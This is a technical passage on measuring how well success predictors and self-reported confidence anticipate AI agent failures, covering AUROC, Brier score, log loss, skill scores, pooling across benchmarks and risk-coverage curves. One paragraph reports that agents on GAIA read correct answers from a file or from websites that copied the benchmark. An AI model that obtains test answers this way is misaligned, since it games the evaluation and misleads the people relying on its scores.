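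The improvement on τ-bench started from a low level. All the agents were severely overconfident there, and for most of them, keeping only the highest-confidence attempts raised accuracy no more than keeping a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and their advantage was modest. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page lists an AUROC of 0.57 and an accuracy of 60% for that model on τ-bench. The standard error of this AUROC is about 0.12 if each of the 26 tasks counts once and 0.05 if all 130 attempts are treated as independent. Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, so the right value is somewhere in between. An AUROC of 0.57 is therefore compatible with chance, and the trend across models is better evidence than any single score.

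The paper's formula credits a pair only when the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure, whereas the standard definition gives half credit for a tie. If the published scores follow the paper's formula, they are too low for models that often repeat the same number. This might partly explain why Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows an AUROC of 0.41 on τ-bench, which would otherwise mean that the model was slightly more confident when it failed.

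Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes success easier to judge, and that the agent may learn from the simulated customer's replies whether it has done the right thing. On GAIA, nobody responds to a wrong answer, and the open web can mislead an agent without it noticing. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the benchmarks also differ in subject, length and grading. Two benchmarks are enough to refute the idea that discrimination improves automatically as models do, but not to establish which features of a task make failures recognizable, or how agents would do on software engineering or medical questions. Within GAIA, both calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on the harder questions, with large differences between models.

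For each benchmark, the study ran every model with the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scaffold also determines which parts of its own work an agent sees. While preparing the final version, the team found that agents on GAIA could read the correct answers in a file or look them up on websites that had copied the benchmark. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes how the team blocked both. An agent that has found the correct answers has good reason to be confident, so these leaks could distort AUROC as well as accuracy.

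Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks an agent fails. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard reports that on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better inside Anthropic's Claude Code than in the scaffold tested earlier, although corrected grading errors account for some of the gain. After such a change, a developer would have to measure discrimination again, because the old AUROC was computed on a different set of failures.

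## The Brier score and other proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule penalizes both poor ranking, which ECE doesn't measure, and probabilities that are far too high, which AUROC doesn't measure. It gives each prediction a penalty that depends on the outcome, and the expected penalty is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. The best-known rule for yes-or-no outcomes is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

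### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

BS = (1/n) Σ (a(x) − v)²

The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect predictor to 1 for one that is always certain and always wrong. The table gives the squared error for each of the ten inputs and log loss, a second penalty.

| Input | Prediction | Outcome | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
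| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6400 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1600 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.3600 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.1635 | 0.487 |

The predictor in the table has a Brier score of 0.1635, and input 4 alone accounts for 39% of it. The constant predictor of 0.6 has a worse Brier score, 0.24, even though its ECE was better.

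To see why honesty pays, suppose the true probability of success is p and the predictor reports r. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on r, and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p. (The last term is also why even an ideal predictor can't reach a Brier score of 0 when a system's outputs are random.)

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Some natural-looking scores, such as the absolute error |a(x) − v|, are not proper. If an input's true success probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, but reporting 1 gives 0.30. A developer who chose success predictors by absolute error would therefore favor overconfident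 ones.

### Log loss and confident errors

Log loss is also strictly proper. The penalty is −ln a(x) if the system succeeds and −ln(1 − a(x)) if it fails, so it depends only on the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred.

The two rules differ most on confident errors. If the prediction for input 4 had been 0.99 instead of 0.80, its squared error would have risen from 0.64 to 0.98, and its log loss from 1.61 to 4.61. Squared error can never exceed 1, but log loss is infinite when a prediction of exactly 1 is wrong. This one change would leave the Brier score for all ten inputs at 0.198, still better than the constant predictor's 0.24, but would raise the log loss to 0.786, making it worse than the constant predictor's 0.673.

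Language models that report their confidence sometimes give 100%, and a single failure at that level makes the log loss of the whole test set infinite. The usual remedy is to limit how extreme a prediction can be. Decision Science News recounts that the statistician Robert Winkler treated probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001 in a 1971 study, which caps the penalty at 6.9. But the cap is arbitrary, and it can determine the result when a model's predictions are often certain and occasionally wrong.

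Log loss does have an advantage when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on 1 input in 100 of some kind and the predictor says 1 in 1,000. That mistake adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, less than a hundredth of what it costs to say 0.5 when the truth is 0.6. Under log loss, the two mistakes add 0.014 and 0.020. Someone who cares about the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of failure will barely see it in a Brier score. (Both rules are averages over possible decision costs, and log loss gives more weight to the lopsided ones.)

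### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.1635 doesn't show whether the predictor is poorly calibrated or poor at telling successes from failures. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to divide the score into parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation that uses the same algebra as the proof above.

Put all inputs with the same prediction f_k into one bin, and let s_k be the success rate in that bin. The mean squared error within the bin is (f_k − s_k)² + s_k(1 − s_k). Let w_k be the bin's share of the inputs and b the base rate. Averaging over bins and rearranging gives

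BS = Σ w_k (f_k − s_k)² − Σ w_k (s_k − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first sum is calibration error, the squared counterpart of ECE. The second is resolution, which measures how far the success rates in the bins are from the base rate. More resolution lowers the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often the system succeeds, so no predictor can change it. Many papers combine the last two terms into one called refinement loss. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a similar decomposition exists for every proper score, including log loss.

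Splitting the ten inputs at a prediction of 0.5 gives two bins, with input 7 (exactly 0.50) in the lower one. The upper bin has a mean prediction of 0.80 and a success rate of 0.833, and the lower bin has a mean prediction of 0.325 and a success rate of 0.25. Calibration error is 0.6 × 0.033² + 0.4 × 0.075², or 0.0029. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.233² + 0.4 × 0.35², or 0.0817. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

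These add up to 0.161, not 0.1635, because the formula is exact only when all predictions in a bin are equal, and here they vary. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) corrects for this by adding the variance of the predictions within bins and subtracting twice their covariance with the outcomes. The table shows this correction for both possible placements of input 7.

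| Term | Input 7 in lower bin | Input 7 in upper bin |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.0029 | 0.0026 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.0817 | 0.0305 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| Sum of Murphy's terms | 0.1612 | 0.2121 |
| Variance within bins | 0.0173 | 0.0209 |
| Twice the covariance within bins (subtracted) | 0.0150 | 0.0695 |
| Brier score | 0.1635 | 0.1635 |

Moving one input between bins cuts resolution by more than half. Input 7 is one of the two failures in the upper bin, and the predictor deserves credit for giving it the lowest prediction there. Resolution doesn't reflect this because it compares only bin averages. Stephenson and colleagues recommend counting the within-bin terms as part of resolution, which gives nearly the same value for both placements (0.0794 and 0.0791). When they used few bins on 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the sum of Murphy's three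 terms exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25%.

Giving each of the ten inputs its own bin would make the formula exact but useless, because the whole Brier score would count as calibration error. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) avoids bins by fitting the non-decreasing function of the predictions that best matches the outcomes, and treats the improvement in score as the calibration error. On the ten inputs, the fitted function lowers the Brier score to 0.117, so the calibration error is 0.047, far more than with two bins. Some of that is overfitting, since the function is fitted to the same ten outcomes used to score it. The total Brier score needs neither bins nor a fitted function, which is a good reason to report it alongside its parts.

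A predictor can also have high resolution but rank inputs badly. If a system succeeded on 10% of the inputs given a prediction of 0.9 and on 90% of the inputs given 0.1, the predictor would have high resolution and a very low AUROC. The reversed order would show up as calibration error.

### Equal scores with different faults

Suppose a system succeeds on five of ten new inputs. Predictor A assigns a success probability of 0.6 to each input the system succeeds on and 0.4 to each input it fails on. Predictor B assigns 0.8 to five inputs, and the system succeeds on four of them. Predictor B assigns 0.2 to the other five, and the system succeeds on one of them.

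| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.16 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Predictor A ranks perfectly, but its probabilities are much too close to 0.5. Recalibrating it by moving 0.6 towards 1 and 0.4 towards 0 would bring its Brier score close to 0. Predictor B is already calibrated and can improve only with better information about the inputs.

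The difference affects which inputs a gate accepts. At a threshold of 0.7, a gate using predictor A accepts nothing, while one using predictor B accepts five inputs, including one failure. At 0.5, the gate using A accepts all five successes and no failures, and the gate using B still accepts the same five inputs. An operator who can choose the threshold from past results would prefer A, but one who has to use the probabilities as given might prefer B.

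### Comparing systems with different accuracy

Raw Brier scores are misleading when compared across systems, because the uncertainty term depends on each system's accuracy. A predictor that always gives the base rate b scores b(1 − b), which is 0.24 for a system with 60% accuracy but only 0.0475 for one with 95%. The constant predictor for the 95% system therefore scores far better than the predictor in the table, even though it uses no information about individual inputs.

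The skill score corrects for this by comparing the predictor with the constant one:

skill = 1 − BS / [b(1 − b)]

A perfect predictor has a skill of 1, the constant predictor has a skill of 0, and anything worse has negative skill. For the ten inputs, skill is 1 − 0.1635/0.24, or 0.32. Skill is positive only when resolution exceeds calibration error.

Comparing a Brier score with that of a constant prediction can change how a published result looks. In the study of terminal tasks by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite, much better than the small models' scores. But always predicting its success rate, 0.728, would have scored about 0.20. GLM-5.2's predictions therefore had slightly negative skill, mainly because they were too high.

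The skill score is not itself proper. Its denominator depends on the outcomes, so an error counts for more in a test set where nearly everything succeeds or nearly everything fails. A forecaster can therefore improve its expected score by reporting probabilities that differ from its true estimates. Gneiting and Raftery report Murphy's finding that this advantage disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows. The problem is minor for a predictor trained with an ordinary Brier score and tested on thousands of inputs, but it matters more on small tests.

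Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, changed the scoring rule instead. Under the Brier score, a calibrated predictor has its worst expected score when it says 0.5, whatever the base rate. Winkler's rule moves that point to the base rate. Pacchiardi and colleagues use it in PredictaBoard to compare predictors for language models of different accuracy. The score for one input is

[(b − v)² − (a(x) − v)²] / D,

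where D is b² if a(x) ≤ b and (1 − b)² if a(x) > b. The numerator is the improvement over the constant predictor. The denominator scales the two sides separately, so that correct certainty earns 1 whether the prediction is success or failure. As long as b is fixed in advance, the rule is strictly proper.

With b = 0.6, input 1 scores 0.98 and input 4 scores −1.75. The average for the ten inputs is 0.29, close to the skill score of 0.32. The two can differ more when a system is very accurate. If b is 0.95, a prediction of 0.99 scores 0.96 when the system succeeds and −31 when it fails. These scores average out correctly over many inputs, but on a test set with few failures, a single failure can determine the average.

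PredictaBoard's baseline predictors, classifiers trained on the text of questions, did poorly by this measure. Most were slightly better or worse than the constant predictor, and the best scored about 0.15. Predictors built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, did worse than simpler ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign of poor calibration.

Neither correction makes two test sets equally hard to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations.

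### Effort, ability and confidence as predictors

Most work on self-assessment asks a language model only how confident it is. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other questions work better. Twelve models attempted 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics, science and social understanding. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection of language model tests, and the hard ones came from newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam.

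After answering, each model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence: how much effort it had put in, how well it had understood the problem and how able it was to solve it. Three concerned feelings or goals: how pleasant the task was, how it affected the model's self-esteem and whether it helped the model reach its goals. The last rated its confidence that the answer was correct. The analysis reversed the effort ratings, so that low effort predicted success, and did not assume that any rating reflects real introspection.

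Effort and ability were usually the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the hard tasks, the best single rating for each model beat confidence by 6.7 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open models. On the standard tasks, the gains were 10.1 and 8.4 points. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results somewhat inflates these gains. It is more convincing that effort was so often the best rating. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added little.

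Bhattacharyya and colleagues also computed the parts of the Brier score for every model. Averaged over the 12 models, their figures are:

| Rating | Calibration error, standard | Resolution, standard | Calibration error, hard | Resolution, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |

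Effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution, but its resolution barely exceeded its calibration error. Used as a probability, it would have scored only about as well as the constant predictor on average. Confidence would have scored much worse, especially on the hard tasks.

The calibration figures deserve less weight than the resolution figures. Ratings from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, so the study converted them by mapping each model's lowest rating to 0 and its highest to 1. Effort ratings spanned the whole scale, but a model that nearly always rates its confidence 8 or 9 can look badly overconfident if it gives a 1 just once. Recalibration could remove much of that disadvantage. Effort ratings also had about twice the resolution of confidence ratings, and recalibration wouldn't close that gap.

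Effort was the best predictor most often on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better when the model mainly had to recall a fact.

All of these ratings came after the answer, so they are assessments of finished work. In a smaller experiment on the hard tasks, six models could decline a question before answering it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. Among the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2% right if it first rated its confidence and 39.4% if it first rated the effort it expected to need. It also became better at choosing which questions to decline. Gemini 3.0 Flash got between 52% and 54% right in every condition. Its ratings before answering helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but it seldom declined those questions.

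## How base rates and pooled tasks change the scores

Evaluators often test a success predictor on inputs pooled from several benchmarks or kinds of task. The AI system usually has a different success rate on each, so a predictor can score well by recognizing the kind of task, even if it can't tell which inputs of that kind the system will fail on.

### A predictor that recognizes only the benchmark

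Suppose an AI system succeeds on 90 of 100 inputs from an easy benchmark and 30 of 100 from a hard one. A success predictor that receives only the benchmark's name assigns a 0.9 probability of success to every input from the easy benchmark and 0.3 to every input from the hard one.

The pool has 120 successes and 80 failures, which make 9,600 pairs of one success and one failure.

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Order | Credit |
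|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 6,300 | Right | 6,300 |
| Hard | Easy | 300 | Wrong | 0 |
| Easy | Easy | 900 | Tie | 450 |
| Hard | Hard | 2,100 | Tie | 1,050 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81. Within each benchmark it is only 0.5, because every pair there is a tie.

The predictor's Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the easy benchmark and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the hard one, which averages to 0.15 on the pool. Always predicting the pooled base rate of 0.6 would score 0.24. The predictor's skill, its relative improvement over that constant prediction, is 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375. Its skill within each benchmark is zero, because it always predicts that benchmark's base rate.

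The pooled scores measure something useful when an operator receives both easy and hard inputs. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the easy inputs and reject the hard ones, which lowers the error rate from 40% to 10%. But an operator whose inputs all resemble the easy benchmark would get no benefit from the predictor, because the gate would accept every input and the system would still fail on 10% of them.

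Pooling can also hide miscalibration. A predictor that always outputs 0.6 is 0.3 too low on the easy benchmark and 0.3 too high on the hard one, but these errors cancel, so it is perfectly calibrated on the pool. A gate that used this predictor with a threshold of 0.5 would accept all the hard inputs, and the system would fail on 70% of them.

All these pooled figures depend on the mix of inputs. In the next table, only the share of easy inputs changes, while both predictors and both success rates stay fixed.

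| Share of easy inputs | Base rate | AUROC, benchmark-only predictor | Skill, benchmark-only predictor | Error of always saying 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.24 too low |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.375 | None |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.24 too high |

Someone who compared the first two rows without knowing the mix might conclude that one predictor was much better than the other.

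### Pooled AUROC as a weighted average

Every success-failure pair either comes from one group of inputs or spans two groups. Pooled AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, so it is a weighted average of the two kinds:

pooled AUROC = w × within-group AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-group AUROC

The weight w is the share of pairs that come from a single group. If group k has S_k successes and F_k failures, and the pool has S and F, then

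w = Σ S_k F_k / (S × F).

In the example, w is 3,000/9,600, or 0.31. The within-group AUROC is 0.5 and the cross-group AUROC is 6,300/6,600, or 0.95. Their weighted average is 0.81.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of bias in clinical machine learning, also splits the cross-group part by direction. The benchmark-only predictor correctly ranks every easy success above every hard failure, but it wrongly ranks every hard success below every easy failure. This error lowers its score only slightly, because it affects just 300 pairs, compared with 6,300 cross-group pairs ranked correctly.

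w shrinks as the number of groups grows. For K groups of equal size, it can't exceed 1/K, so with 500 such groups, at least 99.8% of the comparisons are between groups. Within-group ranking then has almost no effect on the pooled score.

The Brier score and log loss have no cross-group part. Both add up across groups, as *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out. The skill score does not, because it compares the predictor with a constant prediction for the whole pool. An evaluator can fix this by using each group's base rate as the reference. The benchmark-only predictor's pooled skill is then 1 − 0.15/0.15, or zero, which correctly shows that it adds no information beyond the benchmark's name.

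### When each group is one question

Researchers who study reasoning models often sample many answers to each question. Each question is then a group, and nearly all pairs of answers come from two different questions.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for five open models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. Each answer was scored by the model's certainty while writing it. One such score is the gap between the log probabilities of the most likely and twentieth most likely next tokens, averaged over the answer. On average, 99.05% of the pairs were answers to different questions. This score ranked 80.1% of those pairs correctly, but only 58.3% of the pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as the figure for pairs from different questions.

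Cross-question ranking was better in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and certainty score, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 47. Part of the advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which can appear only in cross-question pairs. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions with mixed results, using a related measure of whether questions with higher average certainty have higher success rates. The cross-question score fell from 0.740 to 0.666, compared with 0.615 for ranking answers within a question. For this certainty score, the remaining difference could not be distinguished from chance.

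Earlier work had reported that probes could predict from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be correct. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed one such probe. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 when problems were pooled but 0.496 within problems. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1.

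Many tests include only one attempt per problem. In that case w is zero, and even a very high AUROC can't show that a predictor detects anything about the attempt itself. Bulut recommends comparing such a predictor with a baseline that receives only the question.

This objection applies to verifiers and to tools that monitor a run. A success predictor that uses only the input gives the same number to every attempt at a question, so its within-question AUROC is always 0.5, however well it ranks inputs, which is its purpose. The corresponding test groups inputs by benchmark, subject or kind of task and checks whether the predictor ranks the inputs within each group.

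### Code and coding agents

The distinction affects how a developer can use a predictor of correct code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each write ten programs per problem. They compared several ways of predicting, without running a program, whether it would pass its tests. When the programming language differed between training and testing, pooled AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, but within-problem AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64.

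One probe used Qwen3-Coder's activations at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. On the languages the probe was trained on, it reached a pooled AUROC of 0.891. A probe on the model's activations as it judged the finished program reached 0.886, so access to the program seems to have added nothing to the pooled score.

For gpt-oss-20b, including the program did help. The probe given only the problem scored 0.720, while the one also given the program scored 0.851, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.772. The within-problem AUROC dropped to 0.609 when the programming language changed. Campos and colleagues conclude that these predictors are better suited to deciding which problems need checking than to choosing the best of several programs for one problem. Most of their results support this, although the gpt-oss-20b probe could probably help choose between programs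 in a language it was trained on.

Pooling several AI systems adds another complication. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models that each attempted the same 500 software issues once. Their predictors used the record of an agent's work up to its twentieth step to estimate whether the run would fail. The pooled AUROC was about 0.62. A score that ignored the run and used only the share of 16 other models that had failed the issue reached 0.92. (That score needs past results on the same issue, so it couldn't serve as a predictor for new issues.)

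Comparing pairs of runs on the same issue removes the effect of issue difficulty but leaves differences between models. The predictors scored 0.60 to 0.61 on those pairs, while ranking the runs by how often each model failed on other issues scored 0.72. When Shi and Assunção looked at pairs in which the generally weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed, the predictors scored about 0.42, worse than chance. The predictors had apparently learned to recognize weak models from the way they worked, without being given the models' names. A fair test of whether a predictor recognizes failing runs has to hold both the task and the AI system fixed.

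### How a change in mix can reverse a comparison

Per-task scores can mislead too. A second predictor, which we'll call the shifted predictor, might rank the inputs perfectly within each of the two benchmarks but use a different scale in each, so that every input in the hard benchmark scores higher than every input in the easy one.

| | Benchmark-only predictor | Shifted predictor |
|---|---|---|
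| AUROC on the easy benchmark | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AUROC on the hard benchmark | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AUROC on the pool | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The shifted predictor scores better than the benchmark-only predictor on both benchmarks but much worse on the pool. With the shifted predictor, a gate that used one threshold to accept 100 of the 200 inputs would accept all the hard ones, and the system would fail on 70% of them. With the benchmark-only predictor, the gate would accept the easy ones, and the system would fail on 10%.

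In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) looked for such reversals in real data. They used 11,019 answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B on four tasks: exam questions, questions about a story, grade-school mathematics and trivia. Each answer had scores from 35 methods of estimating uncertainty, giving 595 pairs of methods to compare. They used about half the answers to decide which method in each pair was better overall, and the rest to check the results.

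In the second half, one method scored higher on all four tasks in 239 of the pairs. In 66 of those, the other method had the higher pooled AUROC for some mix of the tasks. For example, the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer scored higher on all four tasks than a measure of agreement between several sampled answers. Its pooled AUROC was 0.080 higher when the four tasks had equal shares, but 0.079 lower when the mix was half mathematics and half trivia.

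The search covered every possible mix, so finding a reversal under some mix doesn't mean that one is likely in practice. If we ignore which member of a pair won on each task, the order depended on the mix in 422 of the 595 pairs. That number fell to 358 when every task had to make up at least 5% of the inputs. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that checking two tasks at a time can miss reversals, but it would have caught all of them in these data, because each could also occur with only two tasks.

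Aligning the scores across tasks, by replacing each score with its rank among scores for the same task, removed all 66 reversals. Each method's scores then have about the same distribution on every task. If the alignment is exact, the difference between two methods' pooled AUROCs is a weighted sum of their within-task AUROC differences, with no negative weights, so a method with the higher AUROC on every task also has the higher pooled AUROC for every mix of tasks. After alignment, the order of the two methods still depended on the mix for 347 of the 595 pairs, mostly because each method was better on some tasks.

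But alignment also discards information about which tasks are harder. It would raise the shifted predictor's pooled AUROC from 0.34 to 0.81 and lower the benchmark-only predictor's from 0.81 to 0.50. That drop would hurt an operator who wants a gate to reject more of the hard inputs.

The reversals also depended on how the answers were graded. The published labels for the story questions required an exact match with a stored answer, including punctuation and capital letters. A more lenient rule changed 676 of the 2,000 labels. In the first half of the data, the search found 62 reversals among methods that won on every task. At the same mixes, 55 of these held in the second half with the published labels, but only 13 held under all three grading methods in the study. The largest reversal highlighted in the study, between a score based on token entropy and one based on distance in the model's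 activations, disappeared under both alternatives to the published labels. So the count of 66 is partly due to bad labels, though some reversals are robust.

A second test found fewer problems. It compared four confidence scores for one image classifier on photographs with artificial noise, blur and other corruptions. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one score won on all four families of corruption, and no mix of the families in the held-out images reversed any of these results. All four scores came from the same classifier outputs, which may explain why their scales differed less from group to group than those of the 35 language-model methods.

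### The task-identity baseline

The benchmark-only predictor can serve as a baseline in any pooled test. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, give a formula for its AUROC. If b_j is the success rate on task j, it is

baseline AUROC = [Σ S_j F_k over pairs with b_j > b_k + ½ Σ S_j F_k over pairs with b_j = b_k] / (S × F).

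Each sum runs over all ordered pairs of tasks, including each task paired with itself. The formula uses only the number of successes and failures on each task, so an evaluator can calculate the baseline before building any predictor.

Polak and colleagues developed it for a different problem, detecting depression from speech. They pooled five collections of recordings in which between 11% and 52% of speakers were depressed. The baseline was 0.697. Classifiers trained on the recordings scored between 0.629 and 0.725 on the pool, but below 0.5 on a collection left out of training. A simple model could identify which collection a recording came from with at least 97.5% accuracy, so the classifiers could have used this shortcut.

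To test whether they used it, Polak and colleagues removed speakers until every collection had the same share of depressed speakers. The baseline fell to 0.501. For one type of audio features, the gap between pooled AUROC and AUROC on a left-out collection fell from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing the same number of speakers without changing the shares left the gap at 0.209. This is good evidence that the different base rates caused much of the gap, although the confidence intervals were wide once the shares were equal.

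The baseline can be hard to beat for AI agents too. On a benchmark with 134 tasks and 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a baseline from each task's subject area and the difficulty tier that the benchmark's creators had assigned. It reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Adding the model's name raised this to 0.845, while the name alone gave 0.568. Predictors that used the record of the agent's run reached at most 0.752 on the pool, and between 0.498 and 0.542 when comparing runs of the same model on the same task.

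Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting the baseline from a predictor's AUROC and treating the remainder as its real ability. After alignment, the shifted predictor's pooled AUROC is 0.81, the same as the baseline's, so subtraction would give zero. Yet that predictor ranks the inputs within each benchmark perfectly and no longer uses the difference between benchmarks. The baseline shows how high a pooled score can be without any information about individual inputs, but a within-task score is needed to tell whether a predictor has such information.

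### Pooled or per-task scores

The choice depends on which inputs the predictions must rank against each other. If a developer wants to pick the best of several answers, or a reviewer handles only one kind of task, a per-task average is the better summary, because comparisons between tasks are irrelevant and can hide a weak predictor. A per-task average also suits an operator who can set a separate threshold for each task, since even the shifted predictor would then let a gate accept all 120 successes and no failures.

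Ghinassi, Nguyen Gia La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, summarize results on a four-part benchmark with the simple mean of the four AUROCs instead of the pooled score. The parts combine audio, images and text in different ways, and each counts equally, although the smallest has 250 questions and the largest 1,480. This stops the largest part from dominating, but it also gives the noisiest AUROC as much influence as the others.

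The noise gets worse when evaluators split the data into many small groups. A task with only two failures gives a very imprecise AUROC, and AUROC is undefined for a task with no failures. One remedy is to weight each group by its number of success-failure pairs, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do. Groups without both outcomes still drop out, so the average doesn't cover tasks on which the system always succeeds or always fails. Those tasks are the easiest cases for a gate and may make up much of its traffic.

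When a single threshold is applied to mixed traffic, pooled AUROC is a better summary than a per-task average, provided that the test has the same mix of tasks as the expected traffic. The threshold affects which inputs are accepted across tasks, such as a hard mathematics problem or an easy legal question, and a per-task average ignores how inputs from different tasks rank against each other. If the mix is uncertain, an evaluator can record how well successes from each task rank against failures from the same task and from each of the others. Those figures and the tasks' success rates are enough to calculate the pooled AUROC for any mix without new tests.

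Replays of recorded agent runs show how much the decision matters. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave a simulated operator a budget of 2 million tokens to solve as many of 500 software tasks as possible. The operator solved 53 by trying the tasks in turn, and 162 by choosing them by cost and estimated chance of success, starting from another model's results. The second strategy needs only information about differences between tasks. In another set of replays with a different model, stopping bad runs early helped only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84, depending on the budget. The early monitors in the study reached 0.50 to 0.55.

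Many predictors are used for several kinds of decision, so there is a good case for publishing both scores. Campos and colleagues recommend reporting a within-problem measure alongside the pooled one, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues would also report the share of pairs that come from a single group.

In either case, per-task calibration is more informative than pooled calibration, because a predictor that is calibrated on each task is also calibrated on any mix of those tasks. A predictor calibrated only on the pool, like the one that always predicts 0.6, can become badly miscalibrated when the mix changes.

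## Selective risk and risk-coverage curves

Someone who runs a gate mainly wants to know how often the outputs it accepts will be wrong. Selective risk measures this rate directly. AUROC doesn't, because it doesn't depend on how often the system fails. The Brier score depends partly on calibration, which doesn't matter to an operator who can set the threshold from past results. Most work on selective risk comes from selective classification, which studies classifiers that reject their own uncertain predictions, but the definitions also apply to a success predictor that scores inputs before the system runs.

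### Building the curve

Coverage is the share of inputs that a gate accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted inputs only:

coverage = inputs accepted / all inputs

selective risk = failures accepted / inputs accepted

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. To build it for the ten inputs, we accept the input with the highest prediction, then the top two, and so on. The last column shows what would be achieved by a perfect ranking, which places all six successes above all four failures.

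| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Failures accepted | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
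| 1 to 10 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Selective risk need not rise steadily with coverage. It falls from 0.25 to 0.17 as the gate goes from four inputs to six, because inputs 5 and 6 are successes and dilute the failure on input 4. An operator who allows a risk of at most 0.20 could therefore accept six inputs but not four. (PredictaBoard scores predictors by the coverage they reach within such a limit. The risk observed at a threshold is still only an estimate of future risk, and guaranteeing it takes further statistics.)

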